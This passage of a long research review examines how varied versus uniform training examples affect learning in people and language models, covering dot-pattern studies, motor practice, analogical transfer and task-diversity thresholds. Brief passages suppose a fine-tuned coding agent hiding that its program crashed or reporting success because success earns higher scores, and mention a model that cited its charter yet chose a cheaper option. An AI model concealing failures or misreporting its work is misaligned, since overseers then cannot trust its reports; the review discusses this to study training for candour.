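People often master a less varied set of examples faster, so a teacher who judged sets by speed of mastery would often choose the less varied one. How large a disadvantage variety has also depends on when the teacher stops, which may explain why later work found the opposite of a famous result in favour of variety.

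### Dot patterns and the amount of practice

Posner and Keele (1968), in *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas*, taught people to sort patterns of dots into categories. Each category had a prototype, such as a triangle or the letter M, but the learners saw only distorted copies in which the dots had moved. One group trained on small distortions and another on large ones. Both groups then classified new patterns with large distortions, and the group trained on large distortions did better.

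In their abstract, which Psychology Software Tools reproduces with a version of the experiment, Posner and Keele also report that people who had never seen the prototypes classified them more easily than other new patterns. They took this as evidence that people had formed a schema, an abstract representation of what the examples had in common. Later work weakened that conclusion by showing that people could produce the same results by remembering individual patterns and comparing new ones with them. Success on new cases therefore does not prove that a learner has extracted a general rule.

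Gorman points out a problem with the comparison between small and large distortions. Posner and Keele trained people until they reached a set level of accuracy. Large distortions are harder to learn, so the group that trained on them tended to get more practice. Its advantage could have come from the extra practice, the variety or both.

Hu and Nosofsky (2024) gave every group the same 270 training trials. Their 304 students learned three categories, so guessing would give 33% accuracy. Gorman (2024), in *Combined Experiments*, tabulates the results:

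| Training patterns | Accuracy on patterns from training | Accuracy on unseen prototypes | Accuracy on new patterns with large distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small distortions | 86% | 93% | 64% |
| Medium distortions | 70% | 79% | 63% |
| Mixed distortions | 70% | 81% | 59% |
| Large distortions | 53% | 64% | 51% |

The students who trained on large distortions did worst even on new large distortions. They classified only 53% of their own training patterns correctly, so many of the students had probably not learned the categories well enough to generalise. The change in the amount of practice may not be the whole explanation, because Hu and Nosofsky used random prototypes instead of familiar shapes. Recognising a triangle or an M might help a learner make sense of very distorted examples.

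Geometry helps explain why training on small distortions can prepare learners well for large ones. Suppose a small distortion typically moves a dot 1 unit from its place in the prototype and a large one moves it 3 units, each in a random direction. Because the displacements are independent, a dot in a new large distortion is typically √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2 units, from the same dot in a small training distortion, and √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 units, from the same dot in a large training distortion. A learner who classifies new patterns by their resemblance to remembered ones therefore does better when the remembered patterns are close to the prototype.

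An earlier experiment by Hu and Nosofsky (2022) varied the number of patterns instead. One group of students saw the same 15 patterns fifteen times each, while the other never saw a pattern twice. In Gorman's table, the two groups scored 73% and 72% on new patterns with large distortions, so seeing more distinct examples made practically no difference.

Two comparisons of fine-tuning data could disagree for the same reason the two dot experiments did. If a developer trains on varied and uniform chats for the same number of steps, the model may not have learned the behaviour in the varied set when training stops. If training continues until the model does equally well on both sets, the model gets more training on the varied set. Developers who report that variety helped or hurt need to specify whether they held the number of steps or the performance on the training sets constant.

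### Varied practice that did not help

In motor learning, the classic result in favour of variety comes from Kerr and Booth (1978). They had children throw beanbags at a target, with one group practising from 3 feet away and the other from 2 and 4 feet. Twelve weeks later, all the children threw from 3 feet, and those who had practised from 2 and 4 feet did better. Similarity between practice and test can't easily explain this, because the group that did worse had practised at the test distance.

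The result has not proved reliable. Gorman describes a near replication by Willey and Liu (2018) in which the varied group had no advantage at the distance the other group had practised, although it did better at distances new to both. The participants were adults and practised much more than those in the original study, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

A lot of variation can also be worse than a little. In *Applying different levels of practice variability for motor learning*, Caballero, Barbado and colleagues (2024) had 53 adults each throw tennis balls at a wall 1,280 times over two weeks. One group always aimed at the same target. The other three groups aimed at twenty targets scattered within 20, 40 or 60 centimetres of it. The researchers expected the middle level of variation to work best.

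A month after practice ended, everyone threw at the central target. The group with targets within 20 centimetres missed by an average of 8.0 centimetres. The other two varied groups missed by 9.5 and 9.4 centimetres, about the same as the group that had practised on one target, which missed by 9.5. Ten people who had not practised missed by 12.6. With only 11 to 15 people in each practice group, the ranking is uncertain. The study measured accuracy at one familiar target, so it shows more about how variety affected the practised skill than about how well the skill transferred.

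An assumption people already hold sometimes determines how they generalise. DeLosh and colleagues (1997) taught people how one quantity depended on another, using 8, 20 or 50 distinct pairs of values with the same total amount of practice. According to *HTW Modeling*, all three groups did equally well between the values they had learned and tended to continue in a straight line beyond them. Extra pairs within the trained range gave them no reason to assume anything else. Similarly, in Ashkinaze and colleagues' benchmark, 40 ambiguous examples changed language models' answers no more than 5 did.

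Gorman's experiments found both benefits and drawbacks to varied training. In a projectile-launching task, people who had practised from more than one position did better at test than those who had practised from only one. In a second project, about learning a relation between inputs and outputs, people who had trained on a single value could still extrapolate to new regions, and varied training was sometimes a disadvantage. If a learner's assumption is already correct, variety can make practice harder without teaching anything new.

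### Accepting too much

Varied examples can also widen a category. Cohen and colleagues (2001) taught people two categories with three examples each. The examples were close together in one category and far apart in the other. When a new item fell between the categories, people tended to assign it to the more spread-out one.

This inference is often sensible. Suppose items in each category follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 in the narrow category and 3 in the wide one, and a new item lies 3 units from the centre of each. If the categories are equally common, the item is about 18 times as likely to come from the wide category, because a distance of 3 is common there but rare in the narrow one.

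Hahn and colleagues (2005) added the option of answering "neither". People who had trained on a more varied category still accepted items further beyond its outer edge, on the side with no competing category. In the best-fitting model, varied training made people less sensitive to differences between items, which also explained why they did worse on a recognition test. A few studies have failed to find that variety widens categories.

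This wider acceptance is a mistake only if it goes beyond the category's actual boundary. The medical chats include no contrast cases, so they don't show where that boundary is.

Variety can also make learners more selective. The infants in Perry and colleagues' study learned that objects with the same name tend to share a shape. Those who had played with dissimilar objects applied this lesson to new solid objects but not to non-solid substances, for which shape is a poor guide. Those who had played with similar objects tended to apply it to both. Perry and colleagues suggest that varied examples gave the infants a better sense of when shape matters. Varied examples can therefore widen a category while limiting the use of a more general rule.

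### What makes variation helpful

The experiments with strings and dots varied different things. In Gómez's strings, the pairs that the middle words formed with their neighbours distracted learners from the link between the outer words, and varying the middle words more weakened that distraction. Moving the dots obscured the shapes that people had to learn, and there was no competing rule for it to weaken. Variation therefore seems most useful when it breaks up a misleading pattern that learners would otherwise follow, and most harmful when it blurs the pattern that defines the category.

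In the medical case, varying the topic breaks the link between medicine and doubt, which helps to separate candour from its surface features. Varying the quality of the admissions, so that some are frank and others vague, would also make the dataset more diverse, but it would make the behaviour itself less clear.

Raviv makes a similar comparison with machine learning in an image caption on Newswise. Developers rotate, recolour or partly cover pictures of a fox so that a neural network learns to recognise the animal despite these changes. As with people, this slows early learning but improves generalisation.

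It is not always obvious which irrelevant feature to vary. *Task-Irrelevant Phase but not Contrast Variability Unlocks Generalization in Visual Perceptual Learning* reports an experiment in which people practised a visual task. Varying the phase of the patterns, roughly where their light and dark bands fell, helped the improvement carry over to other positions in the field of view. Varying the contrast, which was also irrelevant to the task, did not. The samples were small, and a wider range of contrasts might have had a different effect.

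A learner must also be able to see what the varied examples share, which is a central difficulty in experiments on transfer between stories. Braithwaite and Goldstone (2015) taught people probability problems about sampling with replacement, in which every option remains available after each choice. Some studied problems with similar content, such as people selecting objects, and others studied problems with more varied content. Those who already knew something about the topic learned more from varied problems, while those who knew very little learned more from similar ones.

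This difference could have reflected general ability, so Braithwaite and Goldstone ran a second experiment in which some participants first took a short lesson to help them notice the examples' common structure. Those participants benefited more from varied examples, while the others did better with similar ones. Because the researchers supplied the knowledge themselves, this result is better evidence that knowledge made the difference than the earlier comparison of people who already knew more or less. A test on one group of learners may therefore not show whether varied examples will help a group that starts with different knowledge.

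## When people carry a solution from one story to a new problem

Much of the research on whether people see what different cases have in common uses the radiation problem, a puzzle the psychologist Karl Duncker discussed in 1945. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour at once from different directions, so that they reach full strength only where they meet. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 participants found it, both after prompting.

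Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, had students read a story with the same solution before they tried the problem. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress that many roads lead to. The dictator inside has mined the roads so that small groups can pass safely but a large force would set off the mines. The general divides the army, sends each group down a different road, and captures the fortress when they all arrive together. The story and the problem share the principle of convergence and differ in surface features, since one is about war and the other is about medicine.

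In the first experiment, the researchers told the students to try using the story as a hint. All ten who had read about the divided army proposed converging rays, compared with none of the ten who had read no story. Students also tended to follow a story's ending even when it didn't suit the problem. In another version, the general dug a tunnel under the mines. Although the problem ruled out surgery, 80% of the students who read this version suggested operating or inserting a tube, compared with 43% of everyone else.

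Students were also more likely to find the solution when the story's problem closely matched the doctor's. In a second experiment, some students read about a general who divided the army so that the whole country could see a parade. Given a hint, 49% of them thought of converging rays, compared with 76% of those who read about the attack on the fortress and 8% of those who read no story.

### Noticing and applying

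Gick and Holyoak then tested what happened without the hint. They presented the fortress story and two unrelated stories as a memory test, then gave the students the radiation problem. Some students also read a sentence saying that one of the stories might suggest a solution. Of the 12 students who read it, 11 solved the problem, compared with 3 of the 15 who did not. Two of those three gave incomplete solutions and reported that they had not thought of using the stories. Both groups had remembered the fortress story about equally well, so poor memory does not explain the difference.

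Removing the unrelated stories helped somewhat. When students read only the fortress story, 41% found the solution without a hint. Students who spent ten minutes on the radiation problem before reading the story did no better, at 35%. After a hint, 76% of the two groups combined had found the solution.

*Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) reports that in these experiments, typically about 10% of people solve the problem with no story, 30% after one story, and 75% once they also receive a hint. Most people who could use the story therefore did not notice that it was relevant without the hint.

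A person may never connect the problem with the story, or may see that the story is relevant but fail to work out what it implies for rays and tissue. The medical model could fail on the coding task in either way. It might not treat a crashed program as something to be candid about, or it might do so but fail to identify which of its results the crash made unreliable.

Holyoak and Koh propose that each feature a new problem shares with a remembered one makes the memory a little more likely to come to mind. A story about a fortress shares few obvious features with a medical problem, so the story is hard to recall. To test whether people could apply a solution several days later when the problems were more alike, they recruited students whose psychology textbook explained the radiation problem. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students were asked how to repair the filament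 of a sealed light bulb with a laser that would break the glass at full strength. Of these 21 students, 17 (81%) thought of converging lasers, compared with one of ten students from sections that used other textbooks.

A delay of several days therefore does not prevent transfer. People probably learned the solution more thoroughly from the textbook and class discussion than they would have from reading a story once, but a laser is also much more like a ray than an army is. In a second experiment, Holyoak and Koh found that surface resemblance and shared structure both affected whether people used an earlier case without prompting. Once people knew that the case was relevant, shared structure mattered more than surface resemblance. Testing the medical model on a new disease is like giving it the light bulb problem, and a good score would not predict much about how it would behave in a code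 repository.

### A second story and a stated principle

In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) found that telling people the principle behind a single story did little to help them solve a new problem. Giving them a diagram or asking them to summarise the story didn't help much either. When students instead read two convergence stories and described how they were alike, they often produced a schema of the problem and its solution. The better the schema, the more likely they were to solve the radiation problem. The statements and diagrams also helped a great deal when students read two stories. Perhaps readers of a single story take a general statement as a comment on that story, whereas a second story shows them which details can change.

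Pedone, Hummel and Holyoak (2001) complicate the result for single examples. They showed people diagrams in which one large line, and then several converging lines, pointed at a target. People rarely used the diagrams without a hint, but they did so more often when an added sentence stated the convergence principle. A diagram alone may need words to give it the kind of meaning a story already has.

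FORRT's *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, lists only one attempt, which Boyce and colleagues reported in 2023 in a collection of student projects. It succeeded, and a stated principle again clearly improved transfer from a pair of stories. This supports using two stories together with a stated principle, but it does not test whether the benefit holds in a different setting.

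### Five experiments on comparison and context

In the 1983 experiments, everyone who read two convergence stories also compared them, so either the second story or the comparison could have produced the benefit. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) separated these two effects in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*. In their first experiment, some of the 77 students read the fortress story and a story about a fire chief who has a circle of people throw buckets of water at a blaze all at once. Others read one of these stories and an unrelated one. Half of each group described the similarities between their two stories, and then everyone tried the radiation problem.

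Before any hint, 47% of the students who had compared two convergence stories solved the new problem (9 of 19), but only 16% of those who had read the same two stories without comparing them did (3 of 19). Reading a second convergence story without comparing brought no visible benefit, since 25% of the students who had read just one and made no comparison solved the problem.

A hint removed the advantage of comparing. Including those who solved the problem only after the hint, 68% of the students who had compared the stories solved it, as did 74% of those who had not. Comparison seems to have made students more likely to notice the connection between the stories and the problem, but no better at applying it.

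All this took place in one sitting, and students may have guessed that the stories and the problem belonged together. Catrambone and Holyoak describe an earlier study by Spencer and Weisberg (1986) that made such a guess less likely. In one condition, an experimenter presented the stories and a class instructor later presented the problem as a demonstration. Very few students then solved it without a hint, whether or not they had formed a good schema. But most of Spencer and Weisberg's students had written poor descriptions of what the stories shared, so the study was a weak test of whether a good schema helps.

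In Catrambone and Holyoak's second experiment, 97 students worked on an unrelated psychology study for about half an hour after the stories. Some then received the radiation problem, and the rest received it a week later in a different room. Before a hint, between 6% and 11% of the students in each of the four groups solved it, close to the 10% expected with no story. Students did almost as badly after half an hour as after a week, which suggests that the change of context was a bigger obstacle than the passage of time. A hint raised the total who solved it to 65% after half an hour and 42% after a week, so many students still remembered the solution.

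This experiment also checked whether the extra effort of comparing two stories could alone explain the benefit in the first experiment. The researchers therefore had the students who did not compare the stories summarise them a second time. Hardly anyone in either group solved the problem without a hint, so the check could not settle the question.

In the third experiment, the researchers gave 65 students a better clue in the problem itself. The rays would work if they reached the tumour "all at once", as the soldiers and the water do in the stories. None of the groups did reliably better than 10% before a hint. However, among the students who had compared the stories, 6 of the 15 who had mentioned some part of the convergence solution solved the problem, compared with 1 of the other 18. That difference may partly reflect ability, since the researchers did not decide who wrote a good description.

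Students left to compare the stories on their own often listed irrelevant similarities, such as a hero who saves the day. The fourth experiment, with 90 students, therefore used questions to direct their attention. One set contained general questions about how the goals, obstacles and methods were alike. A more pointed set included, for instance, why all the soldiers had to arrive at the same time, and then why all the water did. Students who answered the pointed questions also worked on a third case, in which a designer lights a model ship in a dark aquarium with several dim spotlights.

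With the reworded problem, 53% of the students who had this fuller training found the solution before a hint, compared with 10% of those who had answered the general questions. With the original wording, the rates were 18% and 10%. Both sets of questions came with model answers that spelled out the convergence solution, and the students had to reproduce these answers from memory. Two stories and an explicit statement of what they shared were therefore not enough for most students in the general-question group to find the solution without a hint.

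The fifth experiment combined three cases with the pointed questions and the reworded problem, and tested 23 students a week later, after an unrelated task. Seventeen of them (74%) solved the problem before getting a hint. The rate was 64% among the 11 students who had read the aquarium case as a story with its solution and 83% among the 12 who had first tried to solve it, but with groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

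The table gives the results for students who compared stories. The last column includes solutions found after a hint.

| Experiment | Training and problem | Time before the problem | Solved before a hint | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two stories | None | 47% | 68% |
| 2 | Two stories | 30 minutes | 11% | 71% |
| 2 | Two stories | One week | 7% | 47% |
| 3 | Two stories, reworded problem | 30 minutes | 20% | 65% |
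| 3 | Two stories, reworded problem | One week | 23% | 62% |
| 4 | Three cases, pointed questions, reworded problem | None or 30 minutes | 53% | 82% of those who tried again |
| 5 | Three cases, pointed questions, reworded problem | One week | 74% | 91% |

With 23 people, the 95% confidence interval for the 74% is about 54% to 87%, so the true rate is uncertain but almost certainly far above 10%. Catrambone and Holyoak state that they cannot tell whether this result required the pointed questions, the third case or both. The fourth experiment suggests that the new wording also helped. A developer could not rely on similar help from wording, because users will not phrase their requests to resemble the training data.

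### Comparing cases in negotiation training

Comparison also helps people learn a more practical skill, negotiation. In *Learning and Transfer* (Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson, 2003), novices learned negotiation strategies, and comparing two cases worked markedly better than studying the same two separately. Novices who had more help with the comparison were more likely to use the strategy in a face-to-face negotiation. In *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, 1999), business students who drew an analogy between two cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy as students who received the cases separately. *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner) reports that when teams negotiated, analysing two cases separately was no better than having no training.

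Even experienced professionals benefit from comparing cases. In *Reviving Inert Knowledge*, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) studied 124 management consultants with an average of about 15 years' work experience. The consultants read two cases about contingent contracts, in which the terms depend on a future event. For example, a buyer and a seller who disagree about next year's sales can agree on a price that rises if sales are high. Half the consultants compared the cases, and half answered questions about each in turn. In a role-play soon afterwards, 59% of the pairs who had compared the cases made a contingent contract, against 33% of the other pairs. Only 17% of the consultants who were not asked to compare the cases made any connection between them, although the cases were on consecutive pages.

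Before the role-play, the consultants also had to recall an example of the same principle, preferably from their own experience. Of the 64 who had compared the cases, 35 recalled a full contingent contract, as did 21 of the 60 who had not. Most of these memories were older than the training, so comparison could not have changed how the consultants first stored them. Gentner and colleagues conclude that comparison produces a schema with fewer incidental details, which matches a wider range of memories than either case does. They use the term "inert" for knowledge that people have but fail to retrieve when it would help.

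The four negotiation papers share three authors, so they are not independent replications. In the consultants' study, the role-play came almost immediately after the training. That study supports the finding that comparison helps, but it provides little evidence about whether the benefit lasts or carries over to a different context.

### From stories to training data

When the medical model's program crashes, nobody tells it that the medical chats are relevant, so its situation is closest to that of the students who received no hint. The developer could rerun the coding task with an added instruction that what the model learned about admitting uncertainty may apply. If the model admits the failure only with the instruction, it can probably apply the principle but does not do so unprompted. If it hides the failure both times, it may be unable to apply the principle, or it may have learned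 something else.

Ashkinaze and colleagues' benchmark, in which models had to infer a user's values from past choices, included a similar test. A general instruction to go by underlying values barely changed the models' answers, whereas an equally general hint helped nearly all of Gick and Holyoak's students. The comparison is loose because the fortress story has only one sensible lesson for the doctor, while the user's choices fitted two explanations equally well.

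Two findings about people probably apply to models too, at least as warnings. Learners who see several cases may still not use what the cases share, and success in the original setting can disappear when the setting changes. Similarly, Anthropic's chat-only safety training was not enough for agents. The causes may differ, but for both people and models, a test in the original setting would have overstated what they had learned.

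The analogy is weaker for comparison, because the students read two or three cases, whereas a model trains on thousands and nobody asks it to compare them. But fine-tuning may have some of the same effect as comparison, because every example changes the same weights. Suppose each of 1,000 chats pushes the weights by one unit in a direction common to all the chats and by one unit in a random direction of its own. The common pushes add up to 1,000 units, while the random ones largely cancel and typically leave about √1,000, or 32. In real training the pushes shrink as the model learns, but what the examples share can still dominate without any instruction to look for it.

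The common direction includes the confounds as well as candour. Similarly, some students noticed that both stories had a hero, and pointed questions helped them focus on convergence instead. Ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations includes no such questions, so a developer would have to provide the guidance another way, for example by adding reasons to the demonstrations.

Models also do not search their training data for a relevant case the way a person searches memory. Fine-tuning changes the weights that process every later input, so "noticing" can only mean that the new input triggers the trained behaviour. People working on the radiation problem have no reason to reject the solution once they see it, but a coding agent may have learned that reports of success earn higher scores. It could then recognise that honesty requires admitting a failure and still not admit it. Baines and colleagues'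 model, which quoted its charter and then chose the cheaper crew, may have failed in this way. A hint or a third story would not necessarily help such a model.

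## How many different tasks a language model needs before it can handle new ones

Researchers can train language models on different numbers of tasks, from a few to many thousands, and see when the models begin to handle new ones. The clearest estimates of the number needed come from small models trained from random weights on artificial tasks. In those experiments, the number of distinct tasks mattered much more than the amount of practice on each. Later studies show that the number needed depends on the training set-up, and for models already trained on web text, repetition sometimes works better than variety.

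### A million examples, divided in different ways

In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained small models to rewrite strings of letters. Each input contains a rule and a string, and the model must apply the rule at the first place where it fits. For example, "iss → art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". The main training sets all had a million examples, so sets with more rules had fewer strings for each rule. The researchers tested the models on 100,000 examples with new rules.

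Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never handled new rules, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did. A million examples provide about 3,333 per rule when split among 300 rules but only 1,000 per rule when split among 1,000, so the models that succeeded had less than a third as many examples of each rule. Models still succeeded when each rule had only a handful of examples.

A model trained on only a few rules can do well in training by memorizing what to do for each one. Memorizing takes more capacity with every added rule, whereas the general procedure of finding the left side and writing the right side takes the same capacity for any number of rules. Gómez's learners, who found the constant part of a string only when the middle word varied widely, may have faced a similar trade-off.

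The exact threshold is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues place the sharp change at around 400 rules, but give the minimum as 300 in some places and 500 in others. The scoring method may also make the change look more sudden than it is. If an answer counts only when all ten of its letters are right, a model that gets 80% of letters right scores about 11%, and one that gets 99% right scores about 90%.

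In another version, the rule did not fit the string in between 10% and 50% of the examples, and the right response was to return the string unchanged. These examples work like contrast cases. Models trained on few rules returned every string unchanged when the rule was new. Models trained on about 400 rules could tell when a new rule applied and carry it out, and the share of contrast cases made little difference. Contrast cases therefore taught the models when to act only when the rules were also varied.

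### The range of rules and strings

A large number of rules did not help if they were all of one kind. A follow-up by the same researchers, *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), restricted the rules to three patterns: repeated letters ("aaabbbccc"), repeated groups ("abcabc") and mirrored groups ("abccbaabc"). Models trained on highly repetitive rules of one pattern could handle new rules that were equally repetitive but failed completely on less repetitive ones. Mixing repeated letters with repeated groups brought no improvement. Models trained on all three patterns could handle less repetitive rules, with high accuracy after training on 5,000 rules but zero accuracy after 500.

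The strings mattered too. In one experiment, the left side of the rule occurred a fixed number of times in every training string but 1 to 20 times in the test strings. The table gives the test accuracy.

| Occurrences in each training string | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 71% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% | 59% | 84% |
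| 20 | 0% | 7% | 28% | 73% |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 0% | 62% | 94% | 94% |

Training on 1,000 rules with varied strings gave better results than training on 2,000 rules with uniform strings. Varying the strings therefore reduced the number of rules needed, but 200 rules were not enough, however varied the strings were. Similarly, the range of users and settings in the medical developer's chats might affect how many treatments the chats have to cover.

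Real training examples are seldom spread evenly over tasks. When Zhang and colleagues gave some rules far more examples than others, models trained on 1,000 rules did much worse on new rules, but models trained on 10,000 or more were hardly affected. The researchers suggest that a rule with less than 0.1% of the examples has little effect on the model. But 0.1% of a million examples is 1,000, and other models had learned to handle new rules from only a handful of examples per rule. More likely, an uneven distribution makes memorising more effective. If ten rules supply 90% of the examples, a model that memorises only those ten gets 90% of its training data right.

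### Inferring the task from examples in the prompt

The rewriting model is given its rule in the prompt. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023), the model has to infer the rule from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. An example consists of eight random inputs, x, and one output, y, which is the weighted sum w·x plus random noise. After each of up to 16 examples, the model predicts the next output.

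The researchers trained models on M different tasks, each a fixed list (w₁ to w_M), and tested them on newly drawn lists. They compared the models with two ideal methods. Each estimates w from the examples so far, then multiplies that estimate, ŵ, by the new inputs to predict the next output.

The memorising method takes a weighted average of the training tasks:

ŵ = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_M w_M

pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / [exp(−E₁ / 2σ²) + … + exp(−E_M / 2σ²)]

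Eᵢ is the total squared error of training task i on the examples in the prompt, the sum of (y − wᵢ·x)² over those examples. The noise has variance σ², which was 0.25 in the main experiments, and exp is the exponential function. The weight pᵢ is the probability that task i produced the examples, assuming that one of the training tasks did. Raventós and colleagues call this method the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator. No other method has a lower expected error on the training tasks.

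The general method is ridge regression, which makes no use of the list of training tasks:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X is a matrix with one row of inputs for each example so far, and y is the column of corresponding outputs. Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and ⁻¹ means the matrix inverse. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The term σ²I pulls the estimate towards zero, which matters most when there are few examples. This method is the best possible for new tasks from the researchers' distribution.

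The two methods give different estimates in a case with one input, where y = wx. Suppose the training tasks were w = 1 and w = −1, the new task is w = 2, and the prompt contains the examples (x = 1, y = 2) and (x = 2, y = 4). The total squared errors of the training tasks are 1 + 4 = 5 and 9 + 36 = 45, so the memorising method puts almost all its weight on w = 1 and estimates w as about 1. Ridge regression estimates (1×2 + 2×4) / (1² + 2² + 0.25) = 10 / 5.25, or about 1.9.

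With up to about 64 training tasks, the main model behaved like the memorising method and did poorly on new tasks. With more, it began to do better on new tasks than memorising would allow, and it eventually came close to ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues place the threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks (2^14 and 2^15). More training on the same tasks made the model more like the memorising method below this threshold, but more like ridge regression above it, even though memorising would have given a lower training error.

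These models also had a fixed budget of 128 million training sequences, or about 7,800 per task at the lower task count and 3,900 at the higher. A smaller model had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. When the researchers doubled the number of inputs from 8 to 16 and then to 32, the threshold roughly doubled each time. It grew much more slowly than the space of possible tasks, which expands exponentially with the number of inputs.

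### Why the threshold moves

Later work corrected the idea that a model past the threshold only becomes more general with training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe training as a contest between the two methods:

log(odds of memorising) = γN^(1−α)ΔL − C

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising method's average error is on the training tasks. C is the penalty for that method's greater complexity, and it rises with the number of tasks because the method has to store them all. The constants α, γ and a third constant inside C come from fitting the formula to a model's behaviour. Early in training, C dominates and the model generalises. As N grows, the first term can overtake C, and the model shifts to memorising.

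Wurgaft and colleagues found that models trained to predict draws from urns slowly drifted towards memorising their training tasks even when there were many of them, contrary to what Raventós and colleagues had claimed. The time until memorising took over grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks, so with enough tasks it might never happen in practice. Wider models memorised more, which suggests that a larger model may need more tasks to avoid memorising.

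Wurgaft and colleagues also measure simplicity independently, as the premise about the simplest remaining rule requires, by compressing the code and data that each method needs. In their account, simplicity competes with fit to the training data, so a model may use the simplest method only for a time. However, they knew both candidate methods in advance, and nobody has such a list for the values a chat model might learn.

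In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained models to predict sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. They found two thresholds in the number of training chains. With fewer than about 94, the model memorised them and failed on new ones. With 94 to roughly 7,000, it handled new chains for a while, then lost the ability as training continued. Above 7,000, it should keep the ability indefinitely, although that figure is an extrapolation from how long memorising took to appear.

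The lower threshold depends on which of two parts of the network learns faster, the one that memorises or the one that generalises. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the generalising part, the threshold roughly doubled. When they told the model which chain produced each sequence, which made memorising easier, the threshold rose tenfold. Neither change altered the variety of the data. In 64 training runs on the same kind of data with 94 chains, the model learned to generalise in some runs but not others, depending on its random starting point.

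The result about chain identity may matter to developers. If every medical chat opens with the same system message, that message could help a model store a separate habit for those chats, just as the chain's identity helped the small model memorise.

### More tasks or more different tasks

In Raventós and colleagues' tests, new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested tasks from outside the training range. Each of their regression tasks was a direction in ten-dimensional space, and all the training tasks lay within a chosen angle of one central direction. Models trained with an angle below about 120° did well only within or near their training range. Models trained with a larger angle did about equally well in every direction, including those almost opposite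 the centre. When the outputs were noisy, the angle needed rose to about 135°.

The researchers then varied both the number of tasks and the angle across 480 models. Models with too few tasks failed on new tasks both inside and outside the range. Models with many tasks in a narrow range handled new tasks inside the range but not outside it, and models with many tasks over a wide range handled both. Adding treatments to the medical chats could likewise produce a model that is candid about every treatment but still hides that a program failed.

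It is easy to overstate how far these models went beyond their training. In ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of the centre, and no direction is more than 60° from that range. A chat model that moves from giving medical advice to running programs may have to generalize much further, but there is no agreed way to measure that distance.

### Models that have already learned from the web

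A pretrained model has already seen a wide variety of tasks, so the thresholds for models trained from random weights may not apply to it. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model Llama 2 on a harder task, in which it had to replace a word in a sentence and then encode the new word by shifting its letters along the alphabet. After training on few rules, the model was right only on sentences that needed no change, but it improved with more rules. With 9,000 rules, halving the training set evenly did not hurt performance, but halving it unevenly did.

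On more realistic tasks, moderate variety helped a little. In *ONLY-IF* (2024), Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model on 20,000 coding examples, and it averaged 64.2% on coding tests. Replacing 2,000 of those examples with general instructions raised the average to 67.1%, above the 66.4% from 75,000 coding examples. Replacing 5,000 raised it only to 64.5%, so too much variety left the model with too little coding practice.

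Replacing half of a model's 20,000 reasoning problems with varied instructions during training raised its average score on tests of general ability from 39.1 to 44.9. A model trained on 80,000 reasoning problems scored only 41.7. However, most of the gain came from one test of following instructions, a skill that the added data taught more directly. Without that test, the average rose from 47.3 to 49.0. The datasets also differed in content and quality, not just variety.

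In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found that repeating a small set of examples worked better than training on new ones. They fine-tuned pretrained models on long worked solutions for a fixed 51,200 training steps. Olmo 3 7B scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on tests of competition mathematics and graduate-level science when it was trained on 400 examples 128 times each than when it was trained on 51,200 examples once each.

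This is almost the reverse of the string-rewriting result, but the models had different things to learn. The rewriting model had to learn a procedure from scratch, while Olmo could already do some mathematics and mainly had to learn to reason at length and reach an answer. After one pass through the large set, it finished only 24% of its answers, compared with 89% after 32 passes through smaller sets. It learned about as well from solutions with wrong final answers as from correct ones, which also suggests that it was learning a way of working more than new mathematics. The 400 examples were a random sample that still covered mathematics, coding and conversation, so the experiment reduced the number of examples much more than the range of domains. Repetition also had limits, as Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, averaged 29% after 8 passes and 12% after 128.

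Other recent results are also mixed:

- Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, found that more varied instructions improved fine-tuned models, but that variety in the wording of the responses tracked performance more closely.
- In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning on 20,000 artificial problems of four kinds did better on unfamiliar mathematics than one trained on 25,000 real coding problems. The comparison changed both the variety and the source of the problems.
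- *MESA* (2026) reports no consistent benefit from adding 736 tasks to the training of two pretrained robot models with the same amount of computing. Better pretraining mattered more, since one model with 10 demonstrations per task consistently beat the other with 100.

The robot tasks used familiar actions with different objects, so they may have added little variety despite their number. When the total amount of training is fixed, adding tasks also leaves less training for each of the original ones.

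### From tasks to values

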